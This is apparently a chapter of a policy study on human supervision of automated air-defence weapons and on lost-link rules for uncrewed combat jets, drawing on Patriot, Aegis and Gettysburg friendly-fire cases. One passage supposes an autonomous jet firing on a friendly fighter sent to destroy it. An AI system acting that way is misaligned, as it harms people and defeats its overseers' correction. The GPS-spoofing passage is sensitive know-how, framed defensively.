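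Aegis crews instruct the system through if-then rules called "doctrines". One doctrine automatically sends IFF queries to contacts in a given area. Another labels a contact friendly, unknown or hostile based on its position, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third removes false tracks such as weather clutter. The crew can switch on each doctrine separately, so a captain can automate the tedious work and still decide on every shot. Patriot crews had less choice. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement already under way.

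Phalanx fires at fast-approaching objects on a course that could hit the ship, and its original design did not check whether they were friendly. In February 1991 the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri. A burst lasts only a second or two, so the crew controls Phalanx mainly by deciding whether to switch it on.

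### Free, tight and hold

A commander can change how much authority a crew has without rewriting its orders. Kahn and colleagues list weapon control status among the controls that forces set up in each theatre to reduce friendly fire. American doctrine has three settings:

- Under weapons free, crews may fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- Under weapons tight, they may fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
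- Under weapons hold, they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

Operators may treat an unidentified contact as a possible target under weapons free, but must not fire on it under weapons tight. A commander could therefore justify weapons free only where almost nobody but the enemy flies. The legal duty to verify targets applies under every status.

A commander can set different statuses for different threats, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft. The same settings would suit an uncrewed jet in radio contact. A controller who saw an airliner heading for the patrol area could send one authenticated word, "hold", and the jet would continue on its route with its sensors running but lose its authority to attack. It would be sensible to let any controller tighten the status but only the mission commander loosen it.

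Self-defence is the weak point of this arrangement, because a weapon under hold may still fire at something its software classifies as an incoming missile. Whether the hold works then depends on whether that classification is correct.

The order "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" stops new launches and requires the crew to destroy any missiles in flight if possible.

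### Patriot over Iraq, 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British accident summary, quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the crew interrogated the track and received no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. The track met all the criteria for a missile, so they fired. Hawley notes that the rules allowed this as self-defence.

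The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without its crew knowing. It also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so the Patriot crew lacked the wider air picture, and they had about a minute to decide. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

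After that, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no missile and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

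Nobody had decided to fire that day. The standby arrangement was a safeguard, but it meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A pilot could make the same mistake with a CCA if "arm" meant different things in different modes.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, compared the nine real missile attacks with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot wrongly engaged roughly one in 20,000 of those sorties, though many never went near a Patriot. That error rate would look excellent in a laboratory, but it was disastrous in the campaign because real targets were so rare.

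Kahn and colleagues recount that in 2005 the board blamed a chain of human and machine failures and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. Kahn and colleagues see the crews' behaviour as automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. People may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its wrong advice. They add that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve each shot, but this did not protect the aircraft because the person confirmed the wrong track.

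An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses on an earlier stage, when armed forces buy software. It argues that if operators can comment only during final testing, the basic design is already too hard to change, and they are left with confusing controls. The 2 April shooting fits that explanation well, since the broad missile criteria that led to the Tornado's loss were also set long before the crew came on duty.

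In the first change, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific permission for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so in Hawley's view the decision took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm in that war because there were no more Iraqi missiles to intercept.

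The Army later added oversight to the firing decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer and that crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

He also reports that these systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he says, developers and users considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

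### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Navy has generally favoured human decisions over automatic ones. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each Aegis contact, and they can identify it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Human decisions can also go wrong, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly fighter.

Early on 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit its target after the two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

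The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and missiles at the group that night, and observers aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Several systems that should have corrected them were not working properly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent IFF failures and repeated losses of Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. A helicopter landing had restricted the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. The Super Hornets therefore showed up as "unknown", as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports.

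The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, so they took the lack of a friendly reply as evidence about the aircraft rather than a fault in their own equipment. Navy training had once encouraged this inference. A 1991 manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned that IFF might malfunction but told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

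Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also found that people throughout the chain of command had missed warning signs, failed to voice concerns and relied too heavily on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites poor cohesion and too little training together. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the carrier group.

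The two launches came within about a minute of each other. Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes after the first report, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire, although someone had already called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

The Navy replaced the captain, started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. An officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Much of the report remains redacted, including the disciplinary measures, so outsiders cannot judge how far the Navy has dealt with the failures of command.

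### Are the supervisors in control?

Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and several shootings of civil and military aircraft, including that of Iran Air Flight 655. They argue that human control over specific targeting decisions has in some situations become meaningless. The machines work too fast and do too much for an operator to deliberate. Russia's Tor-M1 missile system, for example, can reportedly launch eight seconds after identifying a target. Each new automatic function has also left the operator with a smaller but harder job. They say even good training would not fully solve the problem.

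One standard for real control requires operators to understand how the system makes targeting decisions and where it is weak, to know enough about the surrounding situation, and to be able to question the system's conclusions. They should also be able to abort an attack. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked at least enough knowledge of the situation and the ability to question the system. Gettysburg's sailors also fell short of this standard because they did not understand the state of their own IFF.

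According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, has described it as an automated system with human override. Bode and Watts would argue that an override is of little use to an operator who has no reason to doubt the display.

Defenders of these systems answer that people are often the less reliable part. CNAS cites an analysis which found that misidentification, mostly by human operators, caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces in the Afghanistan operations it studied. CNAS expects better software to reduce such errors in air defence, where contacts are fewer and more distinct than on the ground. An article in War on the Rocks adds that a human in the loop can make a system less effective when it must respond at superhuman speed, as in ship defence.

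Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, also argue that a person can have meaningful control without long deliberation. Their example is a fighter pilot who may have only seconds to fire at an aircraft visible only on a screen. They require that the person make an informed, conscious decision, have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and be properly trained to use a weapon that engineers have properly tested. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think milder forms of human control may be enough for certain defensive weapons, but object to unrestrained autonomy among civilians.

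Bode and Watts chose cases in which supervision failed, and nobody publishes how often crews stopped a wrong shot, so it isn't possible to calculate how much protection supervisors provide on average. The accidents do show that having a person at the console doesn't guarantee that a wrong shot will be prevented, in automatic mode or otherwise.

Defenders of automatic fire are right about mass missile attacks. Even Hawley, a critic, agrees that an operator who insisted on managing every shot could be overwhelmed. But the Patriot crews of 2003 faced nine missiles in the whole campaign, using methods the Army had designed for mass attacks. The most useful human decision would have been to keep automatic fire off until such an attack began.

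### How many seconds are left

Whether a person can supervise a shot depends partly on how much time is available. A missile detected 25 km away reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, but in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. Two fighters closing from 100 km at a combined 600 metres per second meet after 167 seconds.

The operator has much less time than that. The defender must stop a missile some distance away, and its own weapon needs time to get there:

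time to decide = (detection distance − stopping distance) ÷ speed − time to classify − weapon flight time

Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 6 km away, while the fighter pilot wants to hit the enemy before the two aircraft are within 40 km of each other. (These distances, the classification times and the flight times are illustrative.)

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s | Fighters closing at 600 m/s |
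|---|---|---|---|
| Time until arrival or meeting | 83 s | 28 s | 167 s |
| Lost to the stopping distance | 20 s | 7 s | 67 s |
| Detecting and classifying | 8 s | 8 s | 15 s |
| Flight of the defender's weapon | 6 s | 6 s | 40 s |
| Left for a person | 49 s | 7 s | 45 s |

A trained operator with 49 seconds can check a second sensor and ask whether any friendly aircraft are due, but one with seven seconds can at most press a stop button, and only if something already looks wrong. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, the operator has an average of about 12 seconds for each, hardly enough for more than a glance.

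Detecting a missile earlier helps the operator more than thinking faster. If a radar aircraft detected the 900 m/s missile at 50 km, the operator would gain another 28 seconds. Without that warning, people cannot realistically approve each shot and have to supervise by setting narrow firing conditions and choosing when to activate them.

In the fighter case, the pilot has enough time to make a real decision about one target, provided the radio link works and the pilot is not busy. An uncrewed jet can also sharply reduce the closing speed by turning away, which a ship cannot do, so lack of time is a weaker reason for a state to let the jet fire automatically.

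### One pilot and several aircraft

The number of CCAs one pilot can supervise is still an open question. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that proposals range from three to eight uncrewed jets per crewed fighter, and that it is unclear which number the US Air Force now expects.

A 2007 study by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain gives a rough upper bound on how many missiles one person can supervise. In the experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, their performance and situational awareness fell significantly. The results also suggested that performance declines markedly once a person is busy for more than about 70 per cent of the time.

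Those participants sat at a desk and supervised missiles that needed little help. A fighter pilot has to fly, watch for threats and talk to others. Suppose each CCA needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75, or 20 per cent of the pilot's time. A pilot with nothing else to do could supervise three jets and stay under 70 per cent. If flying the fighter took up 40 per cent, only 30 would remain, enough for one jet. With eight jets, the pilot could give each one less than three seconds in every 75.

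Averages also understate the peak workload, because a raid is likely to produce requests from several jets at once. In the fighter example, the pilot had 45 seconds, enough for three requests at 15 seconds each. Eight requests would leave under six seconds for each. The designers then have to decide what the jets do when a request goes unanswered. Some enemies get through if the jets hold fire, but if they shoot, the pilot no longer controls those attacks.

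A second operator could share the workload, as an operator aboard the radar aircraft did for Australia's MQ-28. That works only while the jet has a link to the second operator, who also needs to know which requests the pilot has already taken.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in real time, and that with CCAs "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He proposed an interface as simple as a phone's, on which deciding what to shoot would become largely intuitive.

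A simpler display would reduce the workload, but it could also hide the reasons for doubt. A pilot who sees only a red symbol and an "approve" button can decide in a second but can't tell whether the track is false. For a lethal decision, the display should at least show which evidence supports the identification, which evidence is missing and whether the relevant sensors are working. Cropsey also wants people to make their mistakes in simulation first. Simulation would be a good way to test whether pilots notice when the software is wrong.

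### Signs that supervision has failed

A unit can look for these signs in exercises and in its logs:

- Approvals come faster than anyone could read the evidence. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American statement in Geneva that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little judgment, if any.
- Operators accept false targets that the trainers have planted. A high approval rate alone proves little, because the software may simply be right.
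- Operators cannot say which mode the weapon is in, or what their next order will make it do.
- Nobody on watch notices that a sensor or data link has failed.
- An order to stop takes longer to arrive than the attack takes to finish.
- Someone sees contrary evidence and stays silent, or speaks up and is ignored.
- Requests expire before the supervisor has looked at them.

The remedy for most of these is to delegate less until the crew can cope. A commander can move the jets from weapons free to weapons tight or weapons hold, assign fewer jets to each pilot, or switch off automatic fire. Redesigning the controls takes longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so a state should look for these signs before awarding the production contract.

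## Keeping control when the radio link fails

Most of those remedies need a working radio link. A jet that cannot receive the order "hold" keeps the authority it already had, unless its designers arranged otherwise. An uncrewed aircraft's lost-link behaviour is what its programmers and planners have set it to do when the link fails. On a fully autonomous jet, this behaviour largely determines whether the aircraft passes the fifth of the seven tests, which requires authority to attack to end by itself when nobody can reach the aircraft.

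American civil aviation rules distinguish a lost link from a flyaway, according to a National Academies glossary. A link is lost when the remote pilot can no longer manage the flight. In a flyaway, the aircraft also stops behaving predictably, because it has no lost-link procedure or is not following the one it has. An aircraft that loses its link remains under procedural control unless it becomes a flyaway, which nobody controls.

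### Five choices for an aircraft out of contact

The software first has to determine that the link has failed. A banked wing can block an antenna for a few seconds, so an aircraft that reacted at once would constantly abandon missions, but one that waited 20 minutes might attack in the meantime. Planners have five basic choices for what the aircraft does after the waiting time.

If the link fails, the jet can fly home on a route loaded beforehand. This returns the aircraft to the state and ends the danger to everyone else, but it also ends the patrol. The jet also risks being shot at by its own side's air defences, because it can't communicate with them. Crewed aircraft face this risk too. The crew of the USS Gettysburg fired on two returning US fighters with pilots aboard.

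The jet can loiter, circling at a safe point until contact resumes. This suits short failures caused by terrain or a faulty relay. But it uses up fuel, and an aircraft that circles in one place is easy to find.

If the radio link fails, the jet can continue on its planned route with its sensors on and its weapons locked. It can still collect information, and the patrol keeps some of its deterrent effect because an enemy cannot easily tell that the jet will not shoot. But the jet cannot fight back if attacked, so the state may lose it.

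**Continuing the attack** is the only one of the five options that still harms the enemy when every link is down. It is easiest to justify for an approved fixed target a few minutes away, where the jet acts much like a cruise missile. It is much harder to justify on a patrol, because nobody can warn the jet about an airliner.

The jet can destroy itself by crashing deliberately or setting off a charge. This can end a flyaway and may keep the software out of enemy hands. But falling debris is a hazard and a false trigger would destroy a working aircraft, so planners would normally keep this as a last resort.

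Planners can combine these responses in sequence. The patrol jet might continue unarmed for five minutes, loiter for 20, fly home, and destroy itself only if it crossed a line short of a neighbour's coast. Planners also need a rule for an attack already under way when the link drops, because a missile in flight may still need updates from the jet that launched it.

Four of the five choices stop the aircraft from attacking. The commander therefore has to decide first whether an aircraft that has lost its radio link may still attack.

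### Bombers that turned back

In the 1950s, the US Air Force needed to get its nuclear bombers off the ground before Soviet weapons could destroy them, but radar warnings might be false and nobody would have time to check them first. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret paper from 1958, describes the Air Force's solution. Officers briefed Strategic Air Command (SAC) crews before take-off to turn for home at a given point on their route unless they had received the "go" word.

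The Air Force first called this procedure "Fail Safe". By late May 1958 its name was "Positive Control", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reports that crews had to check an order to proceed with base command and take it through several cross-checks before acting on it. The turn-back point also changed with every mission. The National Security Archive recounts that in a 1958 exercise called Head Start, B-52 crews on continuous airborne alert received frequent routine messages that needed no answer, while a different form of message would have committed them to combat. If a crew stopped hearing the routine messages, it had reason to suspect its own radio.

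In tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft, and the Air Force expected to get close to 100. The memo mentions no jamming, but at the tested rate one bomber in 20 would still have missed the order to attack and returned home. The Air Force accepted this because the opposite error would have been a nuclear attack that nobody had ordered.

President Eisenhower asked whether the bombers could wait near the turn-back point instead of going straight home, to allow more time for a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the war plan already used almost all of each aircraft's range, so only a small part of the force could circle. The 1958 records show that most of the alert force could not orbit at its fail-safe points until orders came, contrary to the description in *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), though aircraft that refuelled in flight, as in Head Start, could stay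 up. A fighter patrol has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a jet that loiters for 20 minutes may not have enough fuel left to resume its task.

Launching bombers on a false alarm carried some risk even if the crews obeyed the turn-back rule, because the rule could not control how the Soviet Union interpreted their take-off. The chief of staff's memo therefore went too far in promising a launch "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. At the May meeting, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, conceded a certain risk that each side's intelligence might notice the other's flights, though he expected no trouble as long as the bombers stayed clear of Soviet warning radars.

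The memo also warned against launching missiles on an uncertain alarm, because nobody could recall them. Designers can program an uncrewed jet to return home when it receives no signal, as the bomber would, or to carry on, as the missile would.

### What each rule costs

An example with invented figures shows how often each rule leads to the wrong action. Suppose that the link fails on 20 per cent of missions, that commanders want to cancel 5 per cent after take-off, and that the two events are independent. Under "continue unless recalled", the jet wrongly continues when the link has failed and the commander wants to cancel, which happens on 1 per cent of missions. Under "return unless confirmed", it wrongly returns when the link has failed and the commander still wants the mission, which happens on 19 per cent.

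unwanted attacks = link failures × cancellations = 0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

wanted missions lost = link failures × missions still wanted = 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%

If an enemy jams every link, the first factor in both lines becomes 1.

| Rule | Result | Link fails on 20% of missions | Enemy jams every link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unless recalled | Unwanted attacks | 1% | 5% |
| Return unless confirmed | Wanted missions lost | 19% | 95% |

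(The first row is an upper limit for a patrol, since some of those jets would meet nothing to attack.)

In both columns, the state gives up 19 wanted missions for each unwanted attack it avoids. The reliability of the link therefore does not affect the comparison, and on these figures "return" is the better rule whenever an unwanted attack is more than 19 times as bad as a lost mission. That is certainly true for a nuclear bomber and probably true for a fighter patrol near an air route, but a commander in open war might judge an attack on an isolated ammunition depot differently.

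The enemy can also make the link fail more often. Under "return unless confirmed", an enemy can send every jet home with a jammer that costs far less than one jet, so it has a strong reason to jam, and the 20 per cent will rise. Under "continue unless recalled", jamming blocks the recall but does not stop the attack, so the enemy gains less from it. The safer rule, "return unless confirmed", therefore encourages the jamming that makes the aircraft useless. Better software on the jet does not solve this, because an aircraft that receives no signal cannot determine whether its commander wants it to continue or is trying to stop it.

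It is also doubtful that link failures are independent of the need to cancel a mission, because heavy fighting both breaks links and upsets plans. If commanders wanted to cancel 15 per cent of the missions on which the link failed, "continue unless recalled" would lead to unwanted attacks in 3 per cent of all missions instead of 1 per cent.

### Authority that runs out, and relays

A state can make this choice less stark by having the authority to attack expire quickly unless it is renewed. This limit would be much shorter than the end time already in the order. The controller's station might send the patrol jet a coded message every minute, with each message allowing it to attack for the next ten minutes. A brief gap in the link would have no effect, but after ten minutes without a message the jet would lose its authority to attack and fall back on one of the unarmed options.

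If reasons to cancel are equally likely to arise at any point in the two hours, the chance that one arises in any particular ten minutes is about 0.4 per cent. With the link failing on 20 per cent of missions, fewer than one mission in 1,000 could end in an attack that nobody could cancel in time, compared with one in 100 under "continue unless recalled". If half of all link failures were short enough for the jet to wait out, the share of wanted missions lost would also fall, from 19 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

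Expiry also helps the commander when he sends a recall and hears nothing back. He does not know whether the jet received it, but if the jet's authority lasts ten minutes and the software works, he knows that authority will end ten minutes after the last renewal. He can then tell air traffic controllers when that will be.

At 900 km an hour a jet covers 150 km in those ten minutes, which may be enough to cross a narrow belt of jamming, attack and come out again. But if the enemy can jam the whole patrol area for hours, the jet would lose its authority soon after arriving, and the state would be back near the 95 per cent figure. A longer period would restore some of the jet's usefulness but would also allow more attacks that nobody can stop.

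Nearby aircraft can also relay messages. If the direct link and a relay each independently failed on 20 per cent of missions, both would fail on 4 per cent. "Return unless confirmed" would then lose 3.8 per cent of missions instead of 19. The gain would be smaller in practice, because one jammer may block both paths. Narrow radio beams between aircraft are harder to jam, but each relay has to transmit, which stealthy fighters such as the F-22 avoid.

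### The one-hour mine

International law has required some weapons to disarm themselves since 1907. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid thousands of mines, which kept sinking merchant ships after the war ended. Some naval powers then wanted to ban unanchored mines, but weaker navies that relied on them refused. The compromise was the eighth Hague Convention, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they disarm themselves within an hour of leaving the control of the crew that laid them (text reproduced by the Office of the Historian).

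According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop for lawyers, the hour was meant to give a fleeing warship time to escape after dropping mines behind it, while keeping merchant ships that came along later safe. The hour starts when control of the mine ends, just as a time limit for a jet would start when it lost its link.

Anchored mines have no fixed time limit. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and the states that lay them promise "to do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. Once nobody is watching the minefield, the state must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. The drafters evidently accepted a longer life for a weapon that stays where the state put it and whose position others can learn. A jet that keeps to a published zone is somewhat similar, but only while its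 navigation works.

The convention was weak as a treaty because it applied only if every state in the war was a party to it, and states whose mines could not yet comply had only to convert them "as soon as possible". The Chatham House summary nevertheless treats it as customary law that now binds all states, though only for contact mines. The San Remo Manual, from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, goes further and forbids states to lay any mine unless it is neutralised once it has come loose or they have otherwise lost control of it.

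None of these rules covers aircraft, but they are the closest precedent in treaty law for making a weapon's authority lapse. The one-hour limit would not suit a fast jet, which covers about 4 km in 15 seconds, while a mine drifting at two knots moves less than that in an hour.

Later mines waited far longer. The American CAPTOR, designed in the 1970s, was a homing torpedo in a capsule moored to the sea floor. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and any submarine whose sounds matched recordings of friendly ones, and stayed dormant until it detected a target, according to the VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine*, a page by veterans of a naval patrol squadron. An arming delay gave the crew that laid it time to get clear. The Navy meant to place it in allied and international waters to attack Soviet nuclear submarines.

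The National Academies' *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining*, a review from about 2001, counts mines' ability to stay in place around the clock for long periods as an advantage. In the Chatham House account, the law does not require mines that can discriminate to become inactive, even if they break free, because they should attack only lawful targets. Good identification therefore provides some of the protection against unlawful attacks that expiry provides for a contact mine.

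Leaving CAPTOR to wait was an acceptable risk because almost no civilian submarines cross deep water. Even so, its stored sounds would have become outdated, since a neutral navy might buy a new submarine or an ally might refit an old one, and the mine could not receive the new sounds. Airliners pass through a fighter's patrol area every day, which is a strong argument for letting it attack without contact for only minutes, even if a mine might be allowed months.

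Mine designers have since turned to remote control. The National Academies review proposed an acoustic link that would let a commander switch a minefield on or off, or permanently disable it. Chatham House reports that some modern mines already respond to coded sound signals in this way. A navy can therefore lay mines switched off and arm them only with a coded order, much as SAC sent up bombers that could not attack without one.

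The Navy withdrew CAPTOR in 2001 but began work on a successor, Hammerhead, in 2018, according to Seapower's *Navy Is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare* (2026) reports that by 2026 the Navy was ordering components for it from General Dynamics. Hammerhead will also wait for submarines, classify them by sound and release a torpedo, so the Navy also faces the question of how long an unattended weapon should stay armed.

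### When the aircraft did not follow the plan

A lost-link rule works only if the aircraft carries it out. On 13 September 2009 the crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper lost what the US Air Force called "positive control" of it over Afghanistan, and it kept flying towards the country's northern border. An Air Force F-15E shot it down with a missile before it could leave Afghan airspace. According to later accounts, the missile wrecked the engine, and the crew then regained the link and steered the Reaper into a mountain.

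The shootdown worked because an armed fighter was close enough and the Reaper could not fight back. A fully autonomous fighter might fight back if its orders let it shoot at any aircraft that has fired on it, because its software could then treat a friendly pilot sent to destroy it as a lawful target. The ban on attacking friendly aircraft would have to override the rule on self-defence and keep working on a jet that had already malfunctioned.

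In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It should have followed a preset procedure and returned, but it flew about 37 km towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Operators regained control roughly half an hour later and landed it safely. The procedure was sensible, but according to the Navy, a software fault stopped it from running.

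In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealthy uncrewed jet, over eastern Ukraine. Videos show the two aircraft close together shortly before the shot. Russia has not explained the incident. Most outside analysts infer that the operators had lost control of the S-70 and that the fighter pilot destroyed it to keep Ukraine from capturing it. If that was the aim, it failed, because the wreckage fell in Ukrainian-held territory and Ukrainian specialists collected it.

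These three cases come from many thousands of flights, so they cannot be used to estimate how often flyaways happen. But they show that a lost-link procedure needs its own tests, in which testers cut the link without warning at difficult moments. In two of the three cases, the last safeguard was a crewed fighter nearby. An air force with 500 uncrewed jets could not keep a fighter beside each one, and even if it could, the fighters would be more useful as radio relays.

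A jet could meet ordinary airworthiness requirements without anyone having assessed what happens when an enemy jams its command link. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code for military drones, has a chapter on the command link, but its first edition excludes protecting that link from deliberate interference. It also excludes weapons release and any flight in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. It leaves these matters to other forms of national approval.

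### False positions

In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American reconnaissance drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. Iranian officials said their electronic warfare troops had brought it down. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that they had jammed its radio links, which made it start flying home automatically, and had then sent it false satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. American officials said the drone had malfunctioned and that they saw no sign of hostile action.

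Neither side has released evidence that settles the matter. For the engineer's account to be true, the Iranians must have defeated the encrypted military signal or pushed the receiver into relying on something less secure, and many specialists doubted it. The method does work on civil receivers. In June 2012, with the owner's consent, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to make a small uncrewed helicopter descend when it should have hovered.

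The claim matters for lost-link behaviour even if it is untrue, because it describes an attack on the safest of the five choices. A jet that returns when it loses contact relies entirely on its own navigation, and nobody can correct it. False positions also defeat the geographical limits in the mission authorisation, because the software may place the aircraft inside the permitted area when it is actually over a neighbouring country.

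Satellite signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. Military receivers use encrypted signals that an enemy cannot easily counterfeit but may be able to record and rebroadcast with a delay. Special antennas can filter out signals that arrive from the wrong direction. The aircraft can also compare its satellite position with that from an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements without any outside signal. If the two positions differ by more than a set amount, the aircraft should treat the satellite position as doubtful and return to base using the inertial system.

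A good inertial system drifts by very roughly 2 km an hour. After two hours the jet might be 4 km from its calculated position, and over open sea it has no terrain to check against. Planners could keep a margin of 4 km inside every edge of the box. If the patrol's 5,000 square km formed a square, about 3,900 would remain, so resisting false signals this way would reduce the commander's area by about a fifth.

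Satellite signals supply the time as well as the position. An enemy who could set the jet's clock back might keep an authority in force after it should have expired. The software that counts down the ten minutes should therefore use an onboard clock that no outside signal can reset.

### Orders that an enemy cannot forge

Strategic Air Command (SAC) crews checked orders by comparing codes and calling base, and a computer can do the equivalent with cryptography. The commander's station uses a secret key to compute a short code from the text of the order and sends the two together. The aircraft checks that the code matches the text and rejects the order if even one character has changed. If the code is a digital signature, the aircraft carries only the key for checking, so an enemy who recovers that key from a wreck cannot use it to write orders. A relay aircraft also cannot alter an order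 undetected.

Each order also needs a serial number or timestamp, so that the aircraft can reject a genuine "continue" order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. The order should name the aircraft and the mission as well, so that permission for one jet does not arm another.

None of this defeats jamming, since an enemy can block an order without forging one. Under "return unless confirmed", a forged "stop" would gain the enemy little more than jamming would. A forged "attack" is far more dangerous, so the messages that grant or extend authority need the strongest protection. A jet with lost or outdated keys will reject its own commander's recall, which is another reason to let its authority lapse.

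### What forces in Ukraine did about jamming

Radio links have failed constantly in the war in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the operators' skill. Jamming was only one of the causes, but the 20 per cent in the example may still be optimistic against an opponent like Russia.

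Both armies turned to drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect. A jet cannot tow a cable across a patrol area, so the other common solution, software that takes over the final approach after the operator has picked a target, is more relevant here. If the link then drops, the drone carries on. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Her figures are rough, and manufacturers benefit from high estimates, but an army under heavy jamming would want the software even if the true gain were half as large.

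After its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal had switched to artificial intelligence and followed a planned route to a chosen target. The bombers were parked, and the flights lasted minutes.

These forces have in effect chosen to continue the attack when the link fails, as one would expect when an enemy can jam at will. In the cases they describe, though, people had already selected the target, so the cases offer hardly any evidence that software can safely begin an attack without a link, although they are good evidence that it can finish one.

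Jamming and false signals have also made it harder to establish why a drone crossed a border. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. Belarus said electronic warfare had sent drones off course, while Poland called the incursion deliberate. An armed jet that crossed a border because its route home was faulty could start the same dispute with much more at stake, and its owner would need to be able to show what had gone wrong.

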